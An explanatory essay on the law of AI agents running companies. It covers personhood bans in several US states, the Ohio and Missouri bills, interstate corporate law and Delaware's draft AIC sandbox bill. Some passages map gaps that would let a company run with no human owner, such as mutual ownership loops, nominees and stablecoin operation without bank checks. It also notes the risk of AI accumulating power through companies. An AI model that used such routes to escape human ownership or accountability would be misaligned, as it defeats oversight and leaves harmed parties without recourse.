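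Nominees are hard to detect because their documents are genuine. A 2018 study by the FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, examined 106 cases of concealed company ownership and found that criminals often used relatives and associates as informal nominees. The study covered only schemes that investigators had uncovered, so it cannot show how many went undetected. A nominee who takes instructions from an AI agent might be even harder to detect, because there may be no second person whose calls, payments or family ties would reveal the arrangement. However, the agent's computing power is usually paid for from someone's account, which investigators might be able to trace.

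### Operating without a bank

A company can avoid the bank's check as long as it does not need a bank. Bayern's vending machines used Bitcoin for this reason. Businesses that want a steadier price can use stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. A company that holds its own private keys can send and receive money without first being accepted as a customer by a financial firm.

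Suppose Dana's LLC sells garden plans online. In one month, customers pay the LLC $6,000 in stablecoins, and the AI agent spends $1,500 on computing and $500 on an illustrator who also accepts stablecoins. The remaining $4,000 stays at a blockchain address whose private key the agent stores. The agent has run the business for a month without anyone asking Dana for identification. The money belongs to the LLC, as it would in a bank account.

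The LLC will soon need ordinary dollars. Delaware charges it $300 a year, and it or its owners may owe federal income tax. It might also need to pay staff or rent an office. To convert stablecoins into dollars, it would normally use an exchange, which must register with FinCEN and run an anti-money-laundering programme.

The Customer Due Diligence Rule, which requires banks to identify a business customer's 25 percent owners and one controlling individual, does not apply directly to American exchanges that count only as money transmitters. FinCEN's 2014 proposal applied the rule to banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and certain futures firms. Many exchanges ask business customers for similar information anyway, to manage their own risks and keep their banks' trust. Dollars leaving an exchange usually go to a bank account, where the full rule applies.

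Stablecoins also have an issuer, which can often freeze tokens at a particular address. Under the GENIUS Act, a 2025 federal law, issuers licensed in the United States must be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to, and must have programmes to prevent money laundering and identify their customers. An AI agent that held its own keys could still lose the use of its stablecoins. Bitcoin has no issuer, so a court could act only against whoever held the key, or against a regulated firm once the coins arrived there.

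Governments disagree about how much information should accompany these payments. The EU requires crypto firms to collect information on senders and recipients. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from his own self-held address, they must also check who controls it. From July 2027, they will be barred from offering anonymous accounts. In 2020, FinCEN proposed to lower from $3,000 to $250 the threshold at which firms must record and pass on customers' details for cross-border transfers, and to make clear that the rule covered cryptocurrency. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that it withdrew the proposal in November 2026, so the $3,000 threshold remains.

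Payments on most blockchains are public, so investigators can follow the LLC's money from one address to another even when they do not know who holds the keys. Once the money reaches an exchange that has identified its customer, they can ask the exchange for that customer's name. An AI agent that sold only digital services for tokens could put off using such an exchange for a long time. Dana's original business would face an identity check almost immediately, because people who buy garden tools mostly pay by card, and the card processor asks whose account the money is going to.

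## State laws that deny AI personhood or company office

Banks and registries can require a company to name a human, but they cannot stop that person from leaving every decision to software. Some state legislators want to restrict the software itself. Four states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, though these laws change little about who can run a company. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would also have barred AI systems from holding company office, but none has become law.

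### Laws that deny personhood

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho".

The first draft of Idaho's bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" without qualification, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026). This might have gone further than its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, intended, because humans are animals and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object. Her revised version narrowed "animals" to nonhuman animals and preserved the status of any corporation or other business entity that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022.

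That clause probably protects every kind of entity that Idaho recognised at the time, including LLCs, although a literal reading might exclude an LLC formed in 2023. Neither reading would cover a company form that a state invents later, but the law would still not expressly deny that form personhood.

Utah followed in 2024. Under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts, agencies and the legislature, though a later legislature could repeal the law. Utah has no clause protecting corporations, but its definition of legal personhood mentions the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual", which implies that such persons exist.

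The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals to have legal rights, challenged the Utah law in January 2025. Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a June 2026 essay by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, describes the challenge as still pending, which may mean the group appealed.

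North Dakota and Tennessee instead excluded AI from the definition of "person". Under North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361*, passed in 2023, the term does not include "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate ...". Tennessee's 2026 law excludes AI, algorithms, and "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker. It passed the House 93–2 and the Senate 26–6.

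A definition is weaker than a ban because it only affects how courts read other statutes. North Dakota's definition does not apply where another statute defines "person" itself, as LLC statutes commonly do. A court would still be unlikely to decide that software was a person under LLC law alone.

### Why the company is still a person

None of these laws takes personhood away from a company that an AI agent runs. North Dakota's definition of a person covers an "organization", which includes an LLC, according to the state's definitions on Counsel Stack.

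Suppose Dana moves her garden-tool business into a North Dakota LLC and lets her AI agent make the decisions. The LLC is a legal person because Dana filed the right document with the state, regardless of how its decisions are made. If she chose suppliers by rolling dice, the LLC could still own a warehouse and sue a customer, and the dice would not become a person. The same is true if she uses an AI agent. The LLC owns the warehouse and the agent owns nothing, so the agent has no legal rights for the law to take away.

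Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI. The two can coexist legally, since the ban applies to the software rather than the company. Oddly, though, the ban prevents an AI system from owning a warehouse but does not stop a company from buying and selling warehouses whenever the system decides to.

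### Bills that would ban AI managers

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any attempt to appoint one. It would also deny AI systems legal recognition as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property".

The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859* uses almost the same words as Ohio's bill but treats the people behind a company differently. It would let courts pierce the corporate veil if an AI system caused significant harm and someone had deliberately given the company too little money to pay for it. Ohio's bill lists similar grounds but protects parent companies and "key stakeholders" unless the injured person proves one of those grounds.

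Ohio's bill has made little progress. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote. Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators were running out of time before their December deadline. Bills that have not passed expire when the two-year session ends, so the sponsor would have to reintroduce this one in 2027.

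Missouri legislators introduced several versions of a proposal to deny AI personhood or company office. A House committee approved one by 9 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and a Senate committee added the proposal to a broader AI bill. Neither bill passed. Ungovr's *Missouri* reports that the only AI provision passed in the 2026 session was a ban on advertising AI systems as able to provide therapy.

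Oklahoma's House Bill 3546 would have denied personhood to AI systems, though it did not mention company office. The House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it never reached a final Senate vote, and BillTrack50's *HB3546* lists it as dead from 14 May. Rost describes bills in Washington and South Carolina that copied Utah's list of eleven categories. In September, AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) named four states that had enacted such laws, and neither Washington nor South Carolina was among them. The same article says Wisconsin's bill, which also covered marriage and consciousness, "would have" applied, which suggests that it was not enacted.

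New proposals are still appearing. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel planned a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. Most sponsors of earlier proposals were Republicans.

### Three ways to put an AI agent in charge

The table applies both kinds of law to three arrangements that an owner might try.

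| Arrangement | Law that denies personhood | Law that also bans company office |
|---|---|---|
| The operating agreement names an AI agent as manager | The appointment fails, as it probably would anyway | The appointment is expressly void |
| A human manager has promised to follow the agent | Allowed | Uncertain |
| An LLC has no members, and its operating agreement leaves decisions to the agent | Not prohibited, if such an LLC can exist at all | The agent's role is probably void, but the LLC does not automatically dissolve |

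If Dana names her AI agent as manager, the main effect of a law denying personhood is that she could no longer plausibly claim the agent is an "other entity" within the definition of a person. Ohio's wording would remove any remaining doubt. In both cases, the LLC's members would normally manage it instead.

Suppose Dana is the manager and has promised Raj, her co-owner, to carry out the agent's decisions. A law denying AI personhood does not affect this promise, because the rights and duties under the promise belong to Dana and Raj. Even in Utah, a court could order Dana to keep the promise without recognising any right of the agent.

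Under Ohio's bill, Dana might escape the promise by arguing that it makes the agent "serve" in a role similar to a manager's. Her argument would be fairly strong if she could never refuse the agent's decisions. It would be weaker if she could reject anything illegal or expensive, because the agent would then look more like an adviser. The bill would also require whoever controls or operates an AI system to keep "proper oversight and control measures" if its output could affect people's welfare or property. A promise never to intervene is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

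Descriptions of Ohio's H.B. 469 differ on which company roles it bars AI systems from holding. Strohacker (2025), a legislative attorney, writes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that it prohibits them from holding "a leadership position in a business entity". The Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes a ban on any "decision-making role within a company". If courts adopted this broader reading, a shop that let software set its prices might be breaking the law. The bill's text better supports the narrower reading, because "similar role" follows a list of senior positions.

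The rule on property also concerns only whether the law may recognise an AI system as an entity that can control property, not whether software may operate a bank account. The next part of the bill assigns assets "managed" by an AI system to the person responsible for the system, so the drafters evidently expected AI systems to keep managing assets.

The personhood laws do not bar a zero-member LLC run by AI, because the LLC is the legal person. But a judge in Utah or Idaho could cite the state's personhood law to support Scherer's argument that no legislature meant to let software run a company without owners. The law would not prove this, since the legislators hardly discussed companies, but it might be enough to decide a close case.

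Ohio's bill would be a bigger problem for such an LLC. Because no human or company would be in charge, a court would struggle to describe the agent's role as anything but management. The bill has no provision for what happens next. The LLC would still exist, but nobody would be authorised to act for it, so a court might have to appoint someone to close it.

Dana might also get her business back against her will. Ohio's bill assigns an AI system's assets to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". That person could be the LLC, which owns and operates the agent, or Dana, who deployed it before she withdrew. If Dana is responsible, her creditors and heirs would have a claim to a business she meant to give away. She might also be liable for harm the agent caused after she left.

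### Companies formed in another state

Suppose Ohio passes its bill and another state starts to allow AI managers. Dana forms an LLC in that other state, names her AI agent as manager and opens a shop in Columbus. Ohio's bill covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" and is not limited to companies formed in Ohio. But under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of formation governs who may manage the LLC.

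One exception to the doctrine covers the rights of outsiders, as the US Supreme Court noted in *First National City Bank v. Bancec* (1983). An Ohio customer whom the agent had cheated could therefore still rely on Ohio's consumer law.

Another exception covers companies with little connection to the state where they are incorporated. In *Wilson v. Louisiana-Pacific Resources* (1982), a California court applied a California voting rule to a Utah corporation that did almost all its business in California and had most of its shareholders there. In *VantagePoint*, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to do the same for a Delaware corporation. The result may therefore depend on which state's court hears the case first.

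Courts also make exceptions for important public policies. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), the chief executive of a Delaware corporation said it had forced him out for reporting suspected wrongdoing. Removing an officer is normally an internal matter, but a California court applied California law because retaliation against whistleblowers affects the public as well as the company. Ohio could make a similar argument about an AI manager, and it would be more convincing if the manager had endangered customers than if the state merely disapproved of AI managers.

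Ohio could instead refuse to let the LLC do business in the state. Companies from other states must normally register before they open a shop or office there. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court held that corporations are not "citizens" with a constitutional right to equal treatment in every state, so a state may set conditions on their entry. Later decisions have limited this power considerably.

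The uniform LLC act also bars a state from refusing to register an out-of-state LLC because the two states' laws differ. A legislature that has adopted the act could amend this rule, and Ohio's bill would probably need to do so explicitly. As introduced, the bill does not mention registration.

The main constitutional limit on these state laws comes from the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts read it to bar states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it excessively. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois takeover law that applied to companies formed elsewhere, and said Illinois had no interest in regulating those companies' internal affairs. Five years later, in *CTS v. Dynamics*, it upheld an Indiana law on shareholder voting that applied only to Indiana corporations. The Court reasoned that a company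 faces no conflicting voting rules if each state regulates only the companies it has created.

Both decisions favour Dana. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. Ohio could similarly argue that its law regulates shops in Ohio and treats local and out-of-state companies alike. It would have a better chance with a law requiring a responsible human at every shop than with one voiding the appointment of a manager in another state.

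Ohio would have even more trouble keeping Dana's LLC out of interstate sales. In *Allenberg Cotton v. Pittman* (1974), the Supreme Court held that Mississippi courts could not refuse to enforce a Tennessee merchant's cotton contract just because the merchant had not registered in Mississippi. If Dana closed the Columbus shop and shipped garden tools to Ohio customers from a warehouse in another state, Ohio could regulate the tools but probably could not require the LLC to have a human manager.

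Dana might not need to close the shop, because one company can manage another. She could form an Ohio LLC and appoint the out-of-state LLC as its manager. The Ohio LLC's manager would then be a legal person and not an AI system, even though an AI system made the manager's decisions. A court might call this an evasion of the ban, but the bill's wording does not clearly prevent it.

### Arguments for and against the bans

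AI was not the early sponsors' main concern. Liebman reports that Nichols acted after hearing from Idaho's agriculture industry, which feared that animal personhood would interfere with its business. When another legislator asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhumans, Nichols said no and called the bill "proactive". Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, accused environmentalists of using personhood as a weapon.

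Later sponsors have talked more about AI and companies. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites the appointment of AI chief executives as one reason for Tennessee's law. But the law does not mention company office, so it affects such appointments only where another statute requires an officer to be a "person".

Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, wants to stop people from blaming software for their own wrongdoing. "It is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind," he told the Ohio Capital Journal. He also gives the religious reason that humans are made in the image of God and machines are not. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill because he thought a company could otherwise deploy an AI agent and deny responsibility for the harm it caused.

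This concern is reasonable, but American law already addresses much of it by treating a program as its user's tool. A ban on personhood would make it harder for a future court to abandon that position, but it would not help a victim find the responsible person or ensure that person could pay.

TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, opposed Ohio's bill, saying its definition of AI was too broad and its liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, liked the bill's aims but agreed that the definition was too broad, saying it would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. Claggett promised to narrow the definition.

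An AI Frontiers article opposes the bans for a different reason, arguing that they are premature because some form of legal status might eventually make advanced AI agents easier to hold accountable. An agent that could own property would have something to lose if it broke the law. The article does not argue for giving today's language models personhood, and it accepts that a powerful AI system might use property rights or control of companies to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. It favors narrower laws against specific dangers, such as a ban on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market.

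AI Frontiers is right that the existing bans do little to stop an AI system from accumulating power, because the system can work through a company. Its warning that the laws could lock in a mistake is less convincing, because they are ordinary statutes that a legislature could repeal or amend in the same bill that gave AI systems limited rights. The bans mainly restrict judges, who have shown little interest in recognising AI systems as persons.

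As a compromise, Rost suggests that a state could deny AI personhood now but make the law expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or require a review if a scientific body found that understanding of AI had changed significantly. Supporters would give up very little, since they could renew the law if they still agreed with it.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) observed that states were still regulating AI despite the Trump administration's efforts to stop them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

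An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The four personhood laws are unlikely targets because they impose no duties on AI developers. A law like Ohio's, which has rules on liability, safety and reporting accidents, would be a more likely target. Its ban on AI managers might survive even if a court struck down those rules, because states have traditionally made corporate law.

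## Company forms designed for AI managers in Delaware and Argentina

While legislators in Ohio and Missouri were trying to bar AI systems from holding company office, officials in Delaware were drafting a bill for a type of company that only an AI agent could manage. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Each AIC would have one owner and a minimum amount of capital, and it could operate only as part of a supervised trial. A bill in Argentina would create a "non-human corporation", which reportedly would still need a human representative.

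### From a Science essay to a draft bill

The Delaware proposal grew out of "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", a 2023 essay in *Science* by the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who founded Norm Ai, a start-up that sells AI compliance software. The essay took up Bayern's idea of the zero-member LLC and argued that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Gervais and Nay did not want legislators to ban such companies. They reasoned that if an AI agent acts through a company, anyone it injures can at least sue the company.

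In 2025, Delaware's House Joint Resolution 7 led to a working group under the Secretary of State and a "sandbox" subcommittee chaired by Patrick Callahan, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025). A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which officials relax some rules for selected businesses and monitor the results. Delaware News, the state government's news site, listed corporate governance among the sectors the sandbox would cover, along with healthcare and financial services.

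In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin. Spotlight Delaware reports that Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, was the bill's principal drafter.

Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State then made the public case for the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that autonomous commerce is coming anyway and will move offshore if the United States does not offer it an accountable home. They describe Norm Ai as leading a public-private partnership that is developing the framework for companies to take part.

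The draft is much more cautious than the essay. Gervais and Nay thought a company might already be able to operate without any human, whereas the draft requires an AIC to have an owner at all times. But the draft would leave Delaware's LLC Act unchanged, so a founder could still try Bayern's design.

### One owner and one AI manager

The draft defines an AIC's sole member as an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. During the sandbox trial, however, the member could not be an individual, because the successful applicant must become the sole member and individuals cannot apply. Only an "entity" can, and the definition of that term excludes individuals. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member as "a person or an entity", which fits the general definition but not the sandbox rules.

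If Dana wanted an AIC to run her garden-tool business, she would therefore need another company to own the AIC. Suppose she uses Dana Tools LLC, which she owns alone, to form Garden AIC.

The draft defines Garden AIC's manager as an AI agent, which must be software that makes decisions "without routine human supervision or intervention". A manager must usually be a "person", so the draft counts an AI agent as one, but only where the word refers to an AIC's manager. It also makes the manager the company's legal agent, so nobody would need to argue about whether software can have authority to bind the company.

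The AI agent holds an office but has very few rights. It has no share of the profits and could not sue if Dana Tools replaced it. The operating agreement binds the agent, but only the company and its member may enforce it.

A human cannot manage an AIC permanently. If the agent stops working, Dana Tools must run the business itself and appoint another AI agent within 30 days. A court can dissolve an AIC that has gone 30 days without an AI agent. These rules limit the trial to companies managed by AI agents, and presumably also stop ordinary businesses from using the AIC for its liability protection.

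Dana Tools could not use the operating agreement to take over daily management, because the agreement cannot vary the management rules. If it disliked the agent's choice of supplier, it would have no clear right to place a different order itself. It can act less directly by changing the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", and it can dissolve the company at any time. It also owes the company fiduciary duties of loyalty and care, so it could not safely ignore what the agent was doing.

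Under section 81-702 of the draft, "only the member" may bring an action in the company's name to enforce its rights. The agent could recommend a lawsuit against a supplier, but Dana Tools would decide whether to file it. The draft's supporters suggest the agent would have more power than this. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits.

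The operating agreement must summarise how the agent works and how its developer trained it. This could be difficult for someone like Dana, who would probably rent a commercial model whose developer publishes little about its training. She would also have to check whether each model update made her summary wrong.

### What the company knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, but knowledge and intent are hard to define for software. Under the draft, an AI agent and its company are presumed to know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The agent is also presumed to have intended its own acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

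Suppose a supplier emails Garden AIC's agent to warn that some battery chargers can overheat. The agent stores the email, never looks at it again and sells the chargers to a landscaping company. If one starts a fire, Garden AIC would have to show that it did not know the chargers could overheat, so the landscaping company does not have to prove that the agent was aware of the warning when it made the sale.

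The words "can derive" could cover much more than this. A language model trained on a large part of the public internet can work out a great deal if asked the right question, so a court might presume that Garden AIC knew about an obscure safety bulletin on a similar charger, even if nobody had sent it to the agent. The company could presumably rebut this, but it would be hard to prove that a model could not have reached a particular conclusion.

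The presumption about intent is also stricter than the usual rule for people. If a shopkeeper carelessly sells a dangerous charger that burns down a warehouse, the law normally treats him as negligent and doesn't presume that he intended the fire. The stricter presumption could hurt victims as well as help them, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the insured person intended.

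Neither presumption applies to the member, so a customer who wants money from Dana Tools would still have to prove what Dana Tools itself knew or should have known. Outsiders are also deemed to know everything in the AIC's public filings, including its statement of purpose, even if they have not read them.

### Capital and the member's liability

Dana Tools has to put in enough cash at the start to make Garden AIC "adequately capitalized". To meet that standard, the AIC must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and it must have sufficient capital for the kind of business it runs. The Secretary of State would also set a minimum amount, for which the draft gives no figure. The AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that minimum, and it must hold at least the minimum in cash or in securities it can quickly turn into cash.

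Suppose the minimum is $100,000. Garden AIC has assets of $300,000, including $150,000 in cash, and owes its suppliers $120,000. It passes both numerical tests, because its assets exceed its debts by $180,000 and it has more than enough cash.

As long as Garden AIC was adequately capitalized when the agent acted, Dana Tools is not liable merely because the AIC was its instrument or its agent. But Dana Tools is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it allowed the AIC to do business that Dana Tools knew or should have known was outside the statement of purpose. The draft counts a violation as willful even if the person only "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

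If the AIC did not have enough capital at the time, Dana Tools loses this protection but does not automatically become liable for everything. A claimant could argue that the AIC was only an instrument of its owner, but would still have to win that argument.

Suppose the charger fire causes $1 million of damage. Garden AIC then has $1.12 million in liabilities and $300,000 in assets. If only the rule just described applies, Dana Tools owes nothing, and the landscaping company has to share the $300,000 with the suppliers.

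But section 81-402 also requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce this duty. After the fire, Garden AIC would need more than $1.22 million in assets to pass the test. If these sections are read literally, the landscaping company could make Dana Tools contribute at least $920,000, which would leave Dana Tools with very little limited liability.

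A court would have to reconcile these sections with the general rule that a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". It might decide that the duty to add capital covers ordinary trading losses but not a sudden disaster, or that the duty is a separate obligation Dana Tools took on when it joined the sandbox. Zeberkiewicz compares the AIC's protection to that of any other limited liability company, which suggests that the drafters did not intend owners to pay for every disaster. It would help if the drafters said so more clearly, because this is the most important question for prospective owners.

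Even on the stricter reading, the money would come from Dana Tools, not Dana. She has a second layer of limited liability because the sandbox requires the member to be an entity. The applicant must prove when it applies that it has adequate capital of its own, but the draft does not expressly require it to keep that capital afterwards.

### Inside the sandbox

A committee with ten voting members would decide who may form an AIC. The Secretary of State would chair it and choose two of the other members. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with experience in AI. The remaining seats would go to the state's chief justice, its attorney general and the head of its AI Commission. Those three and the Secretary could each send someone in their place. The chief justice might prefer to do so, since disputes about AICs would go to the Court of Chancery and could reach the Supreme Court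 on appeal.

The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application. Applicants must describe the risks to the public, explain how they would end the test and swear that they have the technical ability to shut the agent down. They cannot appeal a rejection.

Applicants can also ask for exemptions from Delaware's laws and licensing rules. The agency responsible for a rule can refuse to waive it, and the committee may not waive criminal or consumer protection law. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that officials would learn from the applications which exemptions businesses wanted. When the reporter asked whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" and that he did not think a company would do this in the real world. The only business the draft excludes is banking, but a nuclear plant would still need a federal licence,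 which Delaware cannot waive.

Each participant would have up to 24 months to complete its test, but the sandbox would last only 30 months, so a company that joined in the tenth month would have 20. The whole act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, when the test will end, how to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse it. Anyone who then dealt with the AIC would be agreeing to have disputes heard only in the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury.

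The draft may also prevent AICs from dealing with consumers. Under section 8007(b), participants may test their product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, again excluding individuals. Garden AIC could sell chargers to a landscaping company but apparently not to a homeowner. This may be a drafting mistake, because the required disclosures include instructions for counterparties to report consumer protection problems. If the exclusion is deliberate, it removes a large part of the danger to the public, but it also prevents a shop like Andon Market from selling to most of its customers.

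The Secretary of State can suspend a participant and order its AIC to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to believe the participant is breaking the law or is about to. Other grounds include harm to the interests of Delaware residents and activity outside the approved test. This is a stronger power than the state has over an ordinary LLC.

The draft does not address what happens to an AIC that still has unpaid claims when the act expires. Some claimants could sue up to three years after an AIC publishes notice of its dissolution. If Garden AIC published its notice in month 30, they could sue until month 66, but the act would have expired in month 36. General rules about expired statutes might preserve their claims.

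### Whether a human must own an AIC

The draft rules out the simplest version of Bayern's design. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change this. Delaware gives an ordinary LLC 90 days to find a new member. If Dana Tools dissolved or went bankrupt, it would automatically stop being the AIC's member, so even a profitable AIC could have to close. The last member's legal representative, or someone appointed by a court, could then wind up the business.

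Dana Tools may transfer only its entire interest in the company, and only to someone eligible to be a member. The transfer takes effect once the company has filed the new member's name with the state, and the new member takes on all the old member's obligations. Any other transfer is void.

But these rules apply to Garden AIC's member, Dana Tools, and not to the owners of Dana Tools. Dana could sell Dana Tools to Raj without changing Garden AIC's public filings, because Dana Tools would still be the member. The draft also does not require Dana Tools to have a human owner, so it could belong to another LLC, which could belong to a third.

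An AIC may not be the member of another AIC, but the ban does not mention indirect ownership. Garden AIC could own an ordinary LLC, and that LLC could be the member of a second AIC.

Dana might even be able to make Dana Tools and Garden AIC own each other. After forming Garden AIC, Dana Tools could admit it as a member, and Dana could then withdraw. Each company would have a member, but neither would have a human owner. If Dana Tools' operating agreement made Garden AIC its manager, the same AI agent would run both companies. The draft's wording does not rule out this arrangement.

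Some people would still have to be involved. The AIC must give its registered agent the name of a "member representative", an individual who acts for the member, and the application must name a human point of contact. The registered agent must keep a staffed office in Delaware and represent more than 50 companies that are not AICs, so an AI agent could hardly set up its own registered agent. But the member representative need not own anything or have any say over the business. Dana could hire someone to fill the role, much as she might hire a nominee.

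The committee is a better safeguard than the ownership rules. It could reject an applicant with no human owner, and the Secretary of State could shut down an AIC whose founder disappeared after approval, but both depend on officials noticing that no human is there. If the legislature made the AIC permanent and dropped the committee, it would need to add a rule about who ultimately owns the member.

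### Whether an AIC could hold and vote shares

An AIC could probably own shares in an ordinary corporation. The draft has no clause about shares, but it makes the AIC a separate entity with power to do everything "necessary or convenient" for its stated purpose, which can be any lawful purpose except banking. If that purpose included investing, a corporation would have little reason to refuse to list the AIC on its stock ledger, because the AIC, unlike the AI agent managing it, would be a legal person.

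The agent would then decide how to vote the shares as part of managing the business. Dana would not have to lend it a login or promise to follow its advice, as she must with shares in her own name. An AIC with enough shares could elect a corporation's directors, who would still have to be human. It could also serve as another stockholder's proxy or as the manager of an ordinary LLC, since any legal person can fill either role.

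The sandbox would make this difficult in practice. An AIC must give its disclosures to a counterparty before interacting with it, which it can't do when buying shares from an unknown seller on a stock exchange. A court might accept the broker as the only counterparty. Otherwise, the AIC would have to buy shares privately from companies that had received the disclosures. It would also have to give up its investments soon after the test ended, so it would be poorly suited to a long campaign to control a listed company.

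Callahan seems to expect AI agents to trade shares regardless. He told a meeting of his subcommittee in June that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. If agents traded through AICs, the disclosure rules for large shareholders would be easier to apply. An AIC is a company, so it could be the beneficial owner of the shares its agent votes, and it would have to report a stake above 5 percent. When an agent votes shares for many unconnected customers, perhaps no one has to report.

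### Criticism and the congressional inquiry

The liability protection has attracted the most criticism. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

Supporters answer that AI agents are already doing business and that somebody should be accountable for them. Callahan said that there is currently no clear party to hold responsible when something goes wrong. This overstates the problem, because American law generally holds users responsible for what their programs do. If an AIC had enough capital, the draft would take away two of the arguments a claimant could use against its owner, that the AIC was the owner's instrument or that it was the owner's legal agent. In return, the claimant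 would get a company with some cash and a record of everything the agent did. That could be a reasonable exchange, but its value depends on a minimum capital amount that nobody has announced.

The draft's treatment of public records is harder to defend. Records that participants submit to the state would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, which Quinn reports has raised questions about transparency. The public could see an AIC's name, member and statement of purpose, but not its application or its accident reports. Officials could share complaints with other agencies, but participants generally could not disclose them to the public. The committee would have to publish a final report, but only after the trial ended.

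Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that the purpose is to try out AI-run commerce "in daylight", but under this draft only officials would see most of it. Businesses may need some confidentiality to protect trade secrets. Requiring the state to publish serious incidents without commercially sensitive details would put little burden on participants.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects to who is promoting the plan. Of the two people who made the public case for it, one would run the programme and the other, Nay, founded Norm Ai, which helped design it. Norm Ai sells compliance software, so it could gain customers if every AIC had to show regulators that its agent obeys the law. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and Nay was writing about the subject three years earlier, but they are a good reason for legislators to get advice from someone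 with no financial stake in it.

Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit". The trial itself would add little, since at the draft's annual tax of $1,000, even 10,000 AICs would bring in only $10 million, or about half a percent of the $2 billion. But when it ended, officials who hope to move the AIC "out of the sandbox" and into permanent law would be judging whether their own trial had succeeded, and they could be tempted to judge it favorably.

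On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the plan. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, he announced an investigation into the "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency" in the initiative. TechSpot reports that he wanted details of safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office told Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter.

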